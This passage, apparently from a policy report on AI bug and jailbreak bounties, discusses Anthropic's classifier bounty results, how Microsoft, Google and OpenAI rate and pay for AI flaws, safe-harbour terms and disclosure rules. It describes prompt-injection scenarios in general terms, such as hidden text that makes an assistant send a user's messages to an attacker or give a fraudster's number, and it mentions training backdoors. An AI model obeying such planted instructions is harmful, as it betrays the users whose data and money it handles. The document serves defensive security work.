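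*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounties that tested successive versions of the safeguards with eight target questions. The older design used separate classifiers for the prompt and the response, while the newer designs use classifiers that read the two together. To save compute, the two-stage version screens everything with a lightweight classifier and uses a more compute-intensive one to check what the first flags. The final version also uses signals from inside the main model.

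| System tested | Effort | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 prototype | About 4,720 hours | None |
| February 2025 public test | About 3,700 hours | One |
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 queries | Four |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 queries | One |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty, but outside experts found some |
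| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | None |

The later rows don't all use the same standard, though they look like steady improvement. Cunningham and colleagues counted the four jailbreaks and the one below them because those jailbreaks produced answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. For the two-stage and final versions, they reported that no jailbreak answered every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder for an attacker to achieve. They also changed the questions and the bounty's payment structure before testing the two-stage version.

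A better basis for comparison is the count of "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of the eight questions at half detail. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries, and the single combined classifier had two in 226,000, so the rate fell by a little over half. But these counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four such attacks, and chance alone would give two or fewer roughly one time in five. The two-stage version had five in 569,000, almost the same rate as the single classifier. Both had lower rates than the older design, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

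### What a round with no winner shows

If nobody wins a round, the vendor learns only that these participants, with this much time and money on offer, did not find a technique that passed its grader on its questions. Such a technique may still exist. No bounty participant fully defeated the two-stage version, for example, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks.

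Even a large round that finds no universal jailbreaks can miss ones that a modest further effort would find. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate per hour of work, finding none in 4,720 hours is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a rate of one in about 1,600 hours. Ten people working full-time could put in that many hours in about a month. Participants differ greatly in skill, so the true rate could be much lower or higher.

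The participants' incentives also limit what the result shows. In the 2024 test, they could collect their money once an answer reached half detail, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful jailbreak. The all-or-nothing standard for a universal jailbreak can also hide serious partial failures, since a technique that gets the model to answer nine questions out of ten would still leave the round without a winner.

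On the other hand, bounty participants have some advantages over real attackers. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to them and told them which answers had passed, while a real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions to see whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the public test, although in normal use it could have updated them or investigated people who kept setting them off. Defeating the safeguards can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with another.

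A bounty is therefore more useful for estimating how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak than for proving that none exists. The four universal jailbreaks of the older classifiers took an average of 27 hours to discover, by the finders' own account, and the one against the single combined classifier took 100 hours. One case is too few to establish a new average, but a vendor that publishes such figures still gives customers more information than a vendor that announces only that nobody won.

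### Narrow, secret and closed to most people

The programmes leave out many topics and kinds of attack. Most of their questions concern biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Anthropic give their top reward only for a single technique that works across the questions, although a real attacker can use a different technique for each step. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues combined all the reports from each participant and found that even the most successful person had got only six of the ten answers in full detail.

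A jailbreak can have large consequences without being universal. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Anthropic's Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak because less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. But after learning of the report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July. The company then opened a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Breadth is only one of four factors in the draft severity scale Anthropic published in July, so a narrow finding can still count.

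Secrecy is a more serious problem. Participants in Anthropic's main programme may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it, or to reveal the questions or details of the classifiers. Other vendors may therefore stay exposed to the same technique, and outsiders can't check whether the questions were realistic or the grading was fair.

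There are good reasons to keep successful jailbreaks and their outputs private, but those reasons don't apply to the number of participants, the hours they spent or how many questions they got through. Anthropic has published these figures for its main tests without showing attackers how to carry out the jailbreaks, and OpenAI could do the same.

The usual defence of restricting who may take part is that the subject matter requires vetting. A successful entry produces dangerous text by design, and the programme permits participants to keep trying until they get it. For the 2024 test, Sharma and colleagues selected people for their available time, experience and demonstrated ethical judgement. They admitted about half the applicants, including some motivated newcomers.

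But Anthropic said it restricted its 2024 and 2025 rounds so that it could give participants timely feedback. Staff time limits how quickly feedback can be given, and an automatic grader can ease that limit. The questions also don't have to be dangerous, since Sharma and colleagues chose ones whose answers would not themselves be hazardous. Anthropic's public test then let anyone attack a system it had not yet deployed.

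Vetting is easier to justify when researchers attack live safeguards, as they do in Anthropic's current programme. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak there could immediately use it for real questions or sell it. A reasonable compromise would be to open tests of unreleased safeguards to everyone and limit tests of live ones to people the vendor has vetted. The open tests would also give newcomers a way to earn an invitation to the live tests.

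Researchers can also sell flaws to 0DIN, a program run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. 0DIN buys flaws in models from many vendors, so a researcher can be paid for a flaw even if the model's maker wouldn't buy it. Because it deals with several vendors, 0DIN is also well placed to notice when one technique works on all their models, which a vendor's own bounty would miss. But 0DIN can't retrain another company's model or change its filters, so the flaw remains until the vendor acts.

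## Rating severity and setting rewards

A jailbreak bounty can offer one fixed prize because every participant attempts the same challenge. An ordinary bounty receives many kinds of findings, from a leaked email to a copied model, so staff have to rate each one's severity before setting a reward.

### How staff arrive at a rating

Most ratings combine three judgements. Impact is what the victim loses, or the attacker gains, if the attack works. Ease of exploitation covers the skill, access and number of attempts the attacker needs. The third judgement is how much the victim has to do. An attack that requires someone to open a file and ignore a warning will fail more often than one that requires nothing from them.

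The best-known public scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), turns such judgements into a score from 0 to 10. Under CVSS version 3.1, a flaw normally scores 7.5 (High) if it lets anyone on the internet read confidential data but not change anything, without an account, special conditions or any action by the victim. If the victim has to take part, the score is normally 6.5 (Medium).

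Bounty programmes adjust these methods to their own products. In its earlier abuse programme, Google set rewards by the impact of an attack, its probability and the type of target. OpenAI's security bounty took its initial ratings from Bugcrowd's taxonomy, then changed them if it judged the likelihood or impact differently. OpenAI promised a detailed explanation to any researcher whose report it downgraded. This promise is useful because earlier research summarised by Piao and colleagues found that disputes over severity regularly frustrate bounty hunters.

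Conventional severity scales fit AI flaws badly, partly because they don't record well how often an attack works. CVSS 3.1 rates attack complexity only as low or high, and an injection that works on 2% of attempts could arguably get either rating. Needing 50 attempts on average is no obstacle to the attacker if each one is an email nobody notices, but it is a serious obstacle if every failure shows the victim a strange message. A triager should therefore record both the reproduction rate and the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker.

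The victim's role in an attack is also harder to judge. In conventional software, needing the victim to click a link is a barrier to the attack because many people won't click. With an AI assistant, the victim may only have to ask for a summary of their inbox, which is what the product is for. A severity scale that counts this request as a barrier will underrate the attack.

A flaw's impact depends heavily on the system around the model. A hidden instruction to forward private messages does nothing in an assistant that can only write summaries, but it can cause a serious breach in one that can send email. A company with a custom integration therefore can't simply copy the model vendor's rating. CVSS measures impact only on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Harmful content may affect none of these, so a chatbot that gives usable weapon-making advice could score zero.

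### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems* contains separate severity tables for AI. The levels are Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Staff use the tables as guidelines and also consider how easy a flaw is to exploit.

The tables supplement Microsoft's older scales. Microsoft treats copying a model from a badly configured storage account, for example, as ordinary information disclosure. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* announced the AI scale in 2023 and divided the new flaws into inference manipulation, model manipulation and inferential information disclosure.

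Inference manipulation changes a model's response without changing the model. Its two types are prompt injection and input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as a picture, so that the model gets it wrong. In 2023 Microsoft preferred to call prompt injection "command injection", because getting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability unless the text substantially changes what the model does. To qualify, a perturbation had to cause errors consistently and have a security impact.

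Microsoft now applies the same conditions to both types. A flaw is Critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the user has to do something, such as click once. If the attacker can only influence the output, the table gives no severity.

Hidden text on a web page could make an assistant give a victim a fraudster's phone number as their bank's. The victim could lose money even though the assistant has not leaked data or taken a privileged action. In 2023 Microsoft said it would assign higher severity to manipulated responses shown to other users or used in decisions affecting them. The current table has no level for this case, so the rating would depend on Microsoft, which can classify other issues at its discretion.

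In model manipulation, an attacker poisons a model during training by tampering with its architecture, training code, training settings or training data. In 2023 Microsoft required researchers to show that the attack had changed the final model. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, had to still work after training. Severity depended on how Microsoft used the model, and attacks that affected only the attacker were out of scope.

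Few outsiders can influence a vendor's training and then examine the result, so this category was hard to report under. The current tables and the Copilot bounty both omit it. Microsoft's 2023 announcement put direct changes to a model's stored weights under the conventional category of tampering.

The severity of inferential information disclosure depends on how sensitive the deduced information is:

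| What the attacker can deduce | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| An unknown detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A whole training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A property of the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
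| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |

The attacker must also be able to reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", which Microsoft does not quantify. An attack that is right 51% of the time about whether a patient's record was in the training data would presumably fail, although that is slightly better than chance.

The table rates theft of a confidential model above extraction of another user's confidential input. But the same input would rate Critical if a prompt injection sent it to the attacker without any action by the user. The victim loses the same text either way, so the severity rating depends partly on which category the triager chooses. A company writing its own scale can avoid this by rating the loss first and considering the technique only when judging how easy the attack is.

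Microsoft's 2023 categories included extraction of a system prompt, but the current ones do not.

For harmful content, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation and does not assign a severity level. It considers how detailed the response is, whether the information is already available and how the user interacted with the product. Content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm must contain information not readily available to the public. Without severity levels, staff have no common scale for comparing a dangerous answer with a data leak.

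### One injection, two ratings

Suppose a researcher hides text in a document that tells an assistant to collect the user's recent messages and send them to an outside address.

In one version, the researcher opens the document in their own account, and the assistant sends out their own messages. The injection has worked, but the researcher could already read those messages. Microsoft put such attacks out of scope in its 2023 announcement. Its current table gives them no severity rating because they harm no other user, so the report would not meet the Copilot bounty's minimum severity of Moderate.

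In the other version, the researcher shares the document with a second test account, and the assistant sends out that account's messages. The flaw is Important if the second user has to click a link before the data leaves. It is Critical if the assistant reads new documents and sends the messages without any action by the user.

It is unclear whether a user who asks the assistant to summarise the document counts as user interaction. Microsoft's table gives "one or more clicks" as its example of user interaction and doesn't mention ordinary requests. It would be more sensible to treat a routine request as no interaction, because an attacker can count on people making it. A programme should state its choice in the rules, since the choice determines which of two severity levels applies.

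The hidden text can be identical in both versions. The researcher gets a rating by showing that the attack affects a victim, and a second account of their own is enough for that.

Microsoft rates flaws in the consumer Copilot using both its AI severity scale and its scale for online services. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* says the company made Moderate flaws eligible for up to $5,000 because even these can significantly affect security and reliability.

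### Google's prices by category and product

Google sets a reward for each category of AI flaw and varies it by product tier. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, according to SecurityWeek. The standard tier includes AI Studio, Jules and the AI features of the other Workspace applications. Most other AI integrations in Google's products are in a third tier.

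The base rewards below come from SecurityWeek, Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, and Miliani's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* (2025).

| Flaw | Product tier | Top base reward |
|---|---|---:|
| Changing a victim's account or data ("rogue actions") | Flagship | $20,000 |
| Changing a victim's account or data | Standard | $15,000 |
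| Leaking sensitive data | Flagship or standard | $15,000 |
| Leaking sensitive data | Other | $10,000 |
| Enabling phishing, stealing a model or manipulating its context | Maximum in any tier | $5,000 |
| Denying service to other users | Standard | $100 |

Google pays a base reward of up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws and can raise it to as much as $30,000 if the report is well written or novel.

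When a finding fits more than one category, Google's panel pays the highest applicable reward. Suppose an attacker plants a false instruction that persists in a victim's assistant. Google pays at most $5,000 if it classes this as context manipulation, but up to $20,000 if the researcher shows that the instruction later makes a flagship assistant delete the victim's files. The higher reward encourages researchers to demonstrate the full consequences, which helps staff rate the flaw. It also tempts researchers to go further than they need to confirm the flaw, so the rules should require test accounts.

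Google and Microsoft disagree most clearly about model theft. Microsoft rates the extraction of a confidential model as Critical, the same level as its worst prompt injections, while Google's reward for model theft is a quarter of its top reward. Miliani describes the theft Google means as the exfiltration of complete, detailed and confidential model parameters. The reward seems low for something so valuable, but Google is putting harm to users ahead of harm to the company. A conventional break-in that exposed a model might also earn more under another of Google's reward tables.

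### OpenAI's November 2026 rewards

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI announced higher rewards for its Security Bug Bounty. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI now pays a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the API platform. The maximum base reward for exceptional critical findings, which OpenAI had already raised in March 2025, stayed at $100,000.

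OpenAI multiplies the base reward by bonuses for report quality, the researcher's loyalty to the programme, and testing priority areas such as new features. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, describes the top case as an exceptional flaw in a recent ChatGPT feature, reported by a researcher at loyalty level "31337" (hacker spelling for "elite"). Bonus factors of 1.30 for the new feature and 1.15 for report quality, together with the loyalty bonus, bring the total to $171,925.

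The article does not give the loyalty factor, but it follows from the total. The other factors bring $100,000 to $149,500, and $171,925 divided by $149,500 is exactly 1.15. The full calculation is therefore:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

A second example supports this inference. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that a flaw allowing one-click takeover of a ChatGPT account would now earn $51,577 instead of $6,500. Applying the same three factors to the $30,000 base gives $51,577.50. The reward rises nearly eightfold, mostly because the new base is about 4.6 times the old reward. The bonuses multiply it by a further 1.7.

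Clubic notes that both amounts are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made. Few researchers will collect every bonus. Someone with no loyalty bonus who sends an excellent report of a $30,000 flaw in an older feature would get $34,500. Because of the loyalty bonus, OpenAI can pay two people different amounts for the same flaw. The bonus may keep experienced researchers from moving to other programmes, but it doesn't help attract new ones.

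OpenAI applies the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet rewarded, and pays any difference on findings it rewarded in the 30 days before the announcement. Without such a rule, a researcher who expected an increase would have a reason to hold back a report, leaving users exposed for longer.

A bug bounty's published maximum is a poor guide to what a typical report earns. Even before OpenAI raised its rewards, an exceptional flaw could earn up to $100,000. Punto Informatico gives the ability to read users' messages as an example of such a flaw, but also reports that OpenAI paid Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a vulnerability that exposed private chats. The increase may not apply to reports of agent hijacking, since OpenAI normally handles those under its separate Safety bounty.

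### Whether AI flaws earn more than others

Most vendors that publish their prices don't distinguish between AI flaws and other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities:

- 20 used one price scale for all flaws.
- 9 paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of comparable severity.
- 4 paid less for AI flaws.

The vendors that paid higher rewards for AI flaws often classed their AI products as "core assets". Piao and colleagues suggest that those paying less may see AI flaws as less harmful or easier to find. None of the 33 vendors offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional vulnerabilities.

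Google's rewards fit this pattern. Its top AI reward is $30,000 with bonuses, but it offers up to $250,000 for a full chain of exploits against Chrome's main browser process. It also offers up to $1.5 million for a persistent takeover of a Pixel phone, including its Titan M2 security chip, that requires no action by the owner, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). The difference partly reflects the work involved, since the Chrome and Pixel attacks usually require several difficult flaws in sequence, whereas one well-placed sentence may be enough to hijack an AI assistant.

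A single scale is the better default for a company with both AI and non-AI products, because it ties the reward to the harm and saves staff from arguing about whether a flaw counts as an AI flaw. Separate rewards make sense if the company wants to draw researchers to a product that has had little testing, though a temporary bonus can do this without changing the severity scale.

### What a larger reward changes

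A larger reward should attract more effort, but only if researchers think they can win it. Suppose a researcher who spends 100 hours looking for a $30,000 flaw has a 5% chance of finding one. The search is worth $15 an hour on average. Spending 40 hours on a 50% chance of finding a $5,000 flaw is worth $62.50 an hour. Raising only the top reward may therefore change little for most researchers. OpenAI's increase for medium- and high-severity findings could matter more than its well-publicised maximum.

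There is better evidence that introducing payment attracts researchers than that increasing it does. When Google began paying for web bugs in 2010, most of the first people to report them were new to Google. In 2025, Google's total payments rose by more than 40% while the number of researchers it paid rose by 13%, according to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, so the average researcher earned more. This could be due to higher rewards, more serious findings, or that year's live hacking events, which accounted for about 20% of the money.

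Reward size can also change what people look for. In May 2026, Google moved money towards high-risk flaws that are hard for AI tools to find, and stopped paying some bonuses for showing that a Chrome flaw could be exploited. In October it quadrupled the base reward for memory corruption in Chrome to $2,000. It also brought back a $2,000 bonus for contributing new fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual inputs to expose flaws. Google said a primary goal of the Chrome bounty was to improve its own testing by learning which vulnerabilities are most severe and hardest to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google quadruples Chrome bug bounty base pay* (2026). GitHub (2026) said it was restructuring its bounty to attract "the research we value". These statements describe the companies' aims and aren't evidence that researchers changed their behaviour.

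Higher rewards can make the average report worse. Someone who can generate reports automatically, with almost no effort, has reason to send even those with only a small chance of being valid, and quadrupling the reward quadruples the expected return on each one. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving many false AI-generated reports. Fewer than one in twenty submissions in 2025 described a real problem, according to Clubic's *Chasse aux bugs*. At that rate, staff who spend an hour on each report need more than 20 hours, on average, to find one real flaw.

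Google began a narrower freeze of its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026. It still accepts reports of supply-chain vulnerabilities, according to Root.cz's *Google zastavil program odměn za nalezení chyb v open-source projektech*, so it could relieve its reviewers without abandoning the whole programme.

Quality bonuses can encourage researchers with a valid finding to explain it properly. OpenAI's 15% bonus rewards a reliable proof of concept, which helps engineers isolate a bug and understand when attackers can exploit it. Google pays $2,000 for certain medium-severity Chrome flaws only if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one. Both companies are right to pay for something staff can use, because length is a poor sign of quality. Google found that the average report had become three times longer since 2023 as researchers began using AI agents. But a quality bonus does not discourage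 invalid reports, since the people sending them wouldn't be paid anyway. A company that gets too many invalid reports needs to limit who can submit, or require working evidence before staff read a report.

Higher rewards may also help a vendor compete with other buyers. Governments and exploit brokers buy ways into phones, so Google has reason to offer large sums for them. For AI flaws, Mozilla's 0DIN is one alternative buyer, and criminals who find an injection that steals data could use it themselves instead of selling it. There is much less public evidence on what other buyers pay for AI flaws, or on whether a larger bounty persuades would-be sellers to report them to the vendor instead.

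Companies compete for researchers' time. Before starting work, researchers can choose which company's products to test, though they can't claim a bounty from Google for a flaw in ChatGPT. Punto Informatico described OpenAI's old rewards as rather low compared with its competitors'. A smaller company can't match OpenAI's or Google's rewards, but it can make the work less risky for researchers by publishing clear severity rules and paying promptly.

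## Giving researchers permission and setting disclosure rules

Testing an AI product often means doing what its terms of use forbid, such as trying to get dangerous advice out of a model. A researcher who does this without the vendor's permission can lose their account or face a lawsuit.

### What researchers risk without permission

Losing an account is the more immediate danger. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Replacing accounts soon costs hundreds of dollars if the company gives no refunds, and is even harder if it also blocks the user's credit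 card and email address. Of the seven companies the paper compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible way to appeal.

Breaking a usage policy also breaches the terms of service, so the company may be able to sue. In the United States, it could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. Another option is Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which covers people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. How either law applies to attacks on a model is unsettled. Both can also lead to criminal charges. Wilfully violating Section 1201 for private financial gain is one ground for such charges, and seeking a bounty might count as that.

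Longpre and colleagues' example from generative AI is OpenAI's attempt to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed, partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. No safety researcher was sued in that case, but legal uncertainty can still change how researchers behave. Longpre and colleagues warn that it may lead them to pick milder attacks or share findings only with close contacts. They base this warning on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Those discussions left out anyone who had given up such research altogether, so they can't show how common the problem is.

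Anonymous reporting would protect some of these people, but when Longpre and colleagues later surveyed 12 reporting systems for their FLARE-AI form, only three allowed it.

### The proposal for two safe harbours

The 2024 paper proposed two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to take or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the tests. If someone else sues the researcher, the company states that the researcher acted in good faith.

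The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith researchers, offers a transparent appeal, and reinstates anyone it wrongly suspended. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results may go against its interests.

In return, researchers must test only what is in scope, report promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company's two commitments would cover tests for any output that the usage policy forbids, as well as security flaws. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic then reserved for themselves.

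One objection to protecting researchers is that an attacker could claim to be one. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards, so a false claim gains the attacker nothing. This answer works for lawsuits but is weaker for account suspensions, because a moderation system has to block or allow someone within seconds. The paper suggests that universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers, give them access keys and answer for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts first and let independent reviewers hear appeals, though researchers would be locked out in the meantime.

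Anthropic's public security bounty has a simpler arrangement. Participants must open their accounts with a HackerOne email address and include their HackerOne username in the requests they send. Anthropic requires these identifiers to help its staff investigate reports, but a company could also use them to stop its moderation system from suspending testers.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper led by Longpre, made legal protection part of a broader plan for disclosing AI flaws. Piao and colleagues summarise its proposals as standardised reporting, legal protections and "supply-chain relays", which would pass a report on to other companies whose products are affected.

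### What the clause has to cover

**Forbidden prompts.** A conventional safe harbour may not cover AI research. IBM's (2025), for example, protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which doesn't include checking whether a recruitment assistant favours men. A company that wants such tests should name them and state which parts of its usage policy it waives. The waiver can be narrow, since someone testing a shop's assistant for prompt injection doesn't need permission to ask it for weapon-making instructions.

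The company should also state outright that it authorises the tests. Many policies only tell researchers to obey all applicable laws, which is circular, since under the CFAA the legality of a test can depend on whether the company authorised it.

**Test accounts.** OpenAI restricts researchers to their own accounts unless it authorises them to use others. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it immediately and delete all copies. Injection tests need a second account as the target, so the clause on test accounts should allow each researcher to have several. Alternatively, the company can supply a pair of accounts filled with invented data.

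**Connected tools.** A company can only give permission for systems it controls. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes systems run by third parties, even those at an Anthropic web address. Suppose a company's assistant can edit appointments in a calendar service run by an outside supplier, and a researcher's hidden instruction makes it delete some of them. The supplier hasn't agreed to the test and could complain or sue. To avoid this, the company can get the supplier's written consent or connect the test version of the assistant to a dummy calendar.

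The model is usually a third-party system too. A company with a custom integration can waive its own rules but not the model vendor's, and the vendor might suspend the company's account after seeing a burst of forbidden prompts. The company should agree on the tests with the vendor before inviting researchers.

Reports can also expose researchers to third parties. GitHub handles this well. Before giving an affected third party the substance of a report, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with their written permission.

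**Illegal material.** A company cannot authorise a crime, and in some jurisdictions it is illegal to knowingly get a model to generate certain content, such as sexual images of children, even for a safety test. The 2024 proposal therefore covers only civil liability, and asks governments to give guidance or pass their own protections. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but this policy concerns computer-crime charges. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer says it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (quoted in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

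Bounty rules should forbid attempts to produce child-abuse material. They should also tell anyone who gets it by accident to stop, leave it out of the report and describe in words what happened. The company needs a lawyer's advice on where these reports must go, because its own staff could break the law by storing an attachment. Of the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, only the AI Incident Database gave reporters any guidance on this material.

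### What vendors and platforms have adopted

After reading a draft of the 2024 paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues found the limits of these terms unclear. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, and Google has confirmed that security researchers can use it. This exception still protects researchers less than a promise not to sue would. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found no major model developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

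The main development since then came on 20 January 2026, when the platform HackerOne (2026) launched standard safe-harbour terms for AI research. Companies that adopt them agree to take no legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims. The announcement does not mention account suspensions, although protecting researchers from them was half of the 2024 proposal.

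HackerOne holds that a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and may not withdraw protection retroactively. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established best practice, but HackerOne names nobody to settle the dispute. Its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Opting in doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company can display the AI safe harbour badge and still refuse reports of jailbreaks. HackerOne named no adopters at launch, so the effect is hard to judge.

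Anthropic's terms have changed little on the point that Longpre and colleagues cared about most. Under its public bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic still decides, "in our sole determination", whether researchers acted in good faith and are therefore protected. Jailbreaks are out of scope under the same rules, but Anthropic invites people to report them by email. Because the safe harbour covers research that follows the policy, someone who reports a jailbreak this way can't be sure that it covers the testing behind the report. Participants in the private jailbreak bounty are better off, because Anthropic gives them a model to attack and expressly authorises the work.

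Piao and colleagues studied 264 vendors and found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. This was the widest gap among the 15 policy elements they compared. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause the difference, because vendors that mention it tend to have fuller policies in general. For example, 65% of them commit to response times, compared with 31% of the others. Piao and colleagues recorded whether a safe harbour clause existed, not whether it covered prompts that break a usage policy, so the 67% overstates how many vendors protect AI testing.

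### Who may publish, and when

Permission to test doesn't settle whether the researcher may tell anyone about the result. The rules differ most in what happens after a fix.

| Programme | Before a fix | After a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google's bounties, including AI | The researcher must give reasonable notice and time to fix the flaw, or lose the reward | The researcher decides what to publish |
| Anthropic's public security bounty | No disclosure without written confirmation | Anthropic supports publication and coordinates the timing |
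| Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty | No disclosure without permission | No disclosure without permission |
| OpenAI's policy for security flaws | OpenAI asks for confidentiality | OpenAI and the researcher agree a timeline |

Google sums up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence", and comments on researchers' drafts if they share them. The jailbreak bounties, with their non-disclosure agreements, come closer to buying silence as well. The contrast is sharpest within Anthropic, which promises in its public rules never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In its private programme, a researcher who finds that a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model needs Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor.

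The public record of a conventional flaw is usually a CVE entry. OpenAI can issue CVE numbers for its own products, and generally does so for important, exploitable vulnerabilities in software it distributes but not for flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). Its CVE policy also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour. An injection that lets an attacker run code through one of OpenAI's desktop applications could therefore get a number, while a similar flaw in the ChatGPT website probably would not.

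This makes some sense, because customers use a CVE entry to learn that they need to install an update, and users of a website have nothing to install. But a company that has connected ChatGPT to its own records may still need to know that those records were exposed before OpenAI fixed the flaw. Without a CVE number or a notice from the vendor, the company may never find out.

### Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix

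The usual argument for keeping a vulnerability secret is that publication should wait until users are safe. With a jailbreak, users may never be safe, because a paraphrase can get past the fix. Even after a fix, publishing the exact text could give attackers a working starting point.

The same fact is a reason not to make researchers wait for a complete fix before disclosing a jailbreak. A vendor could use that condition to keep every jailbreak secret permanently, leaving other vendors exposed. OpenAI's rule is more workable because it allows disclosure once there is a "sufficient mitigation", but OpenAI sets no deadline for reaching one.

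A company can avoid most of the conflict over disclosure by setting separate rules for the findings and the working prompt. On an agreed date, such as 90 days after the report, the researcher should be free to publish which product and version was affected, what an attacker could do, how often the attack worked before and after the fix, and what the company changed. Other vendors and defenders can learn a good deal from these details. The prompt can stay private while close variants still work, except in confidential warnings to other affected vendors. Withholding it makes the result harder for outsiders to verify, so the company should let a few independent researchers repeat the test.

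Many prompt injections need less secrecy. If an email assistant now requires approval before it sends anything to a new address, knowing the wording of an old injection does little to help an attacker against that product. The same text may still work on other assistants, though, so their makers should hear about it before publication.

The agreed date also protects researchers from a vendor that does nothing. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it reserves the right to publish if the vendor does not act with appropriate diligence after being notified. Outside researchers who report flaws to an AI vendor should have the same right.

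## Receiving, reproducing and sorting reports

When a report arrives, staff have to work out whether the behaviour it describes is real, whether somebody has already reported it, and who can fix it. How quickly they can do this depends largely on what the researcher wrote down while testing.

### What a report has to contain

For conventional software, a triager can often check a report with just the version number and the file that triggers the bug. An AI assistant's reply also depends on the earlier conversation, the documents it has read, and settings that the researcher may not think to mention. A usable report should contain the following:

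| What the researcher records | Why the triager needs it |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Closely related models can respond differently to the same text. |
| Product and route of access, such as a website, an API or another company's app | The same model may have different filters and instructions in each. |
| Settings, such as memory or a reasoning mode | The behaviour may occur only when one of them is on. |
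| The full conversation or its identifier | Earlier messages affect later replies. |
| Connected tools and their permissions | They determine what the assistant could actually do. |
| Files, emails and web pages the assistant read | Any of them could contain a hidden instruction. |
| Date, time and time zone | The vendor may have changed the model or its filters since then. |
| Number of attempts and number of successes | They give a first estimate of the reproduction rate. |
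| What should have happened instead | It isn't always obvious which rule the assistant broke. |

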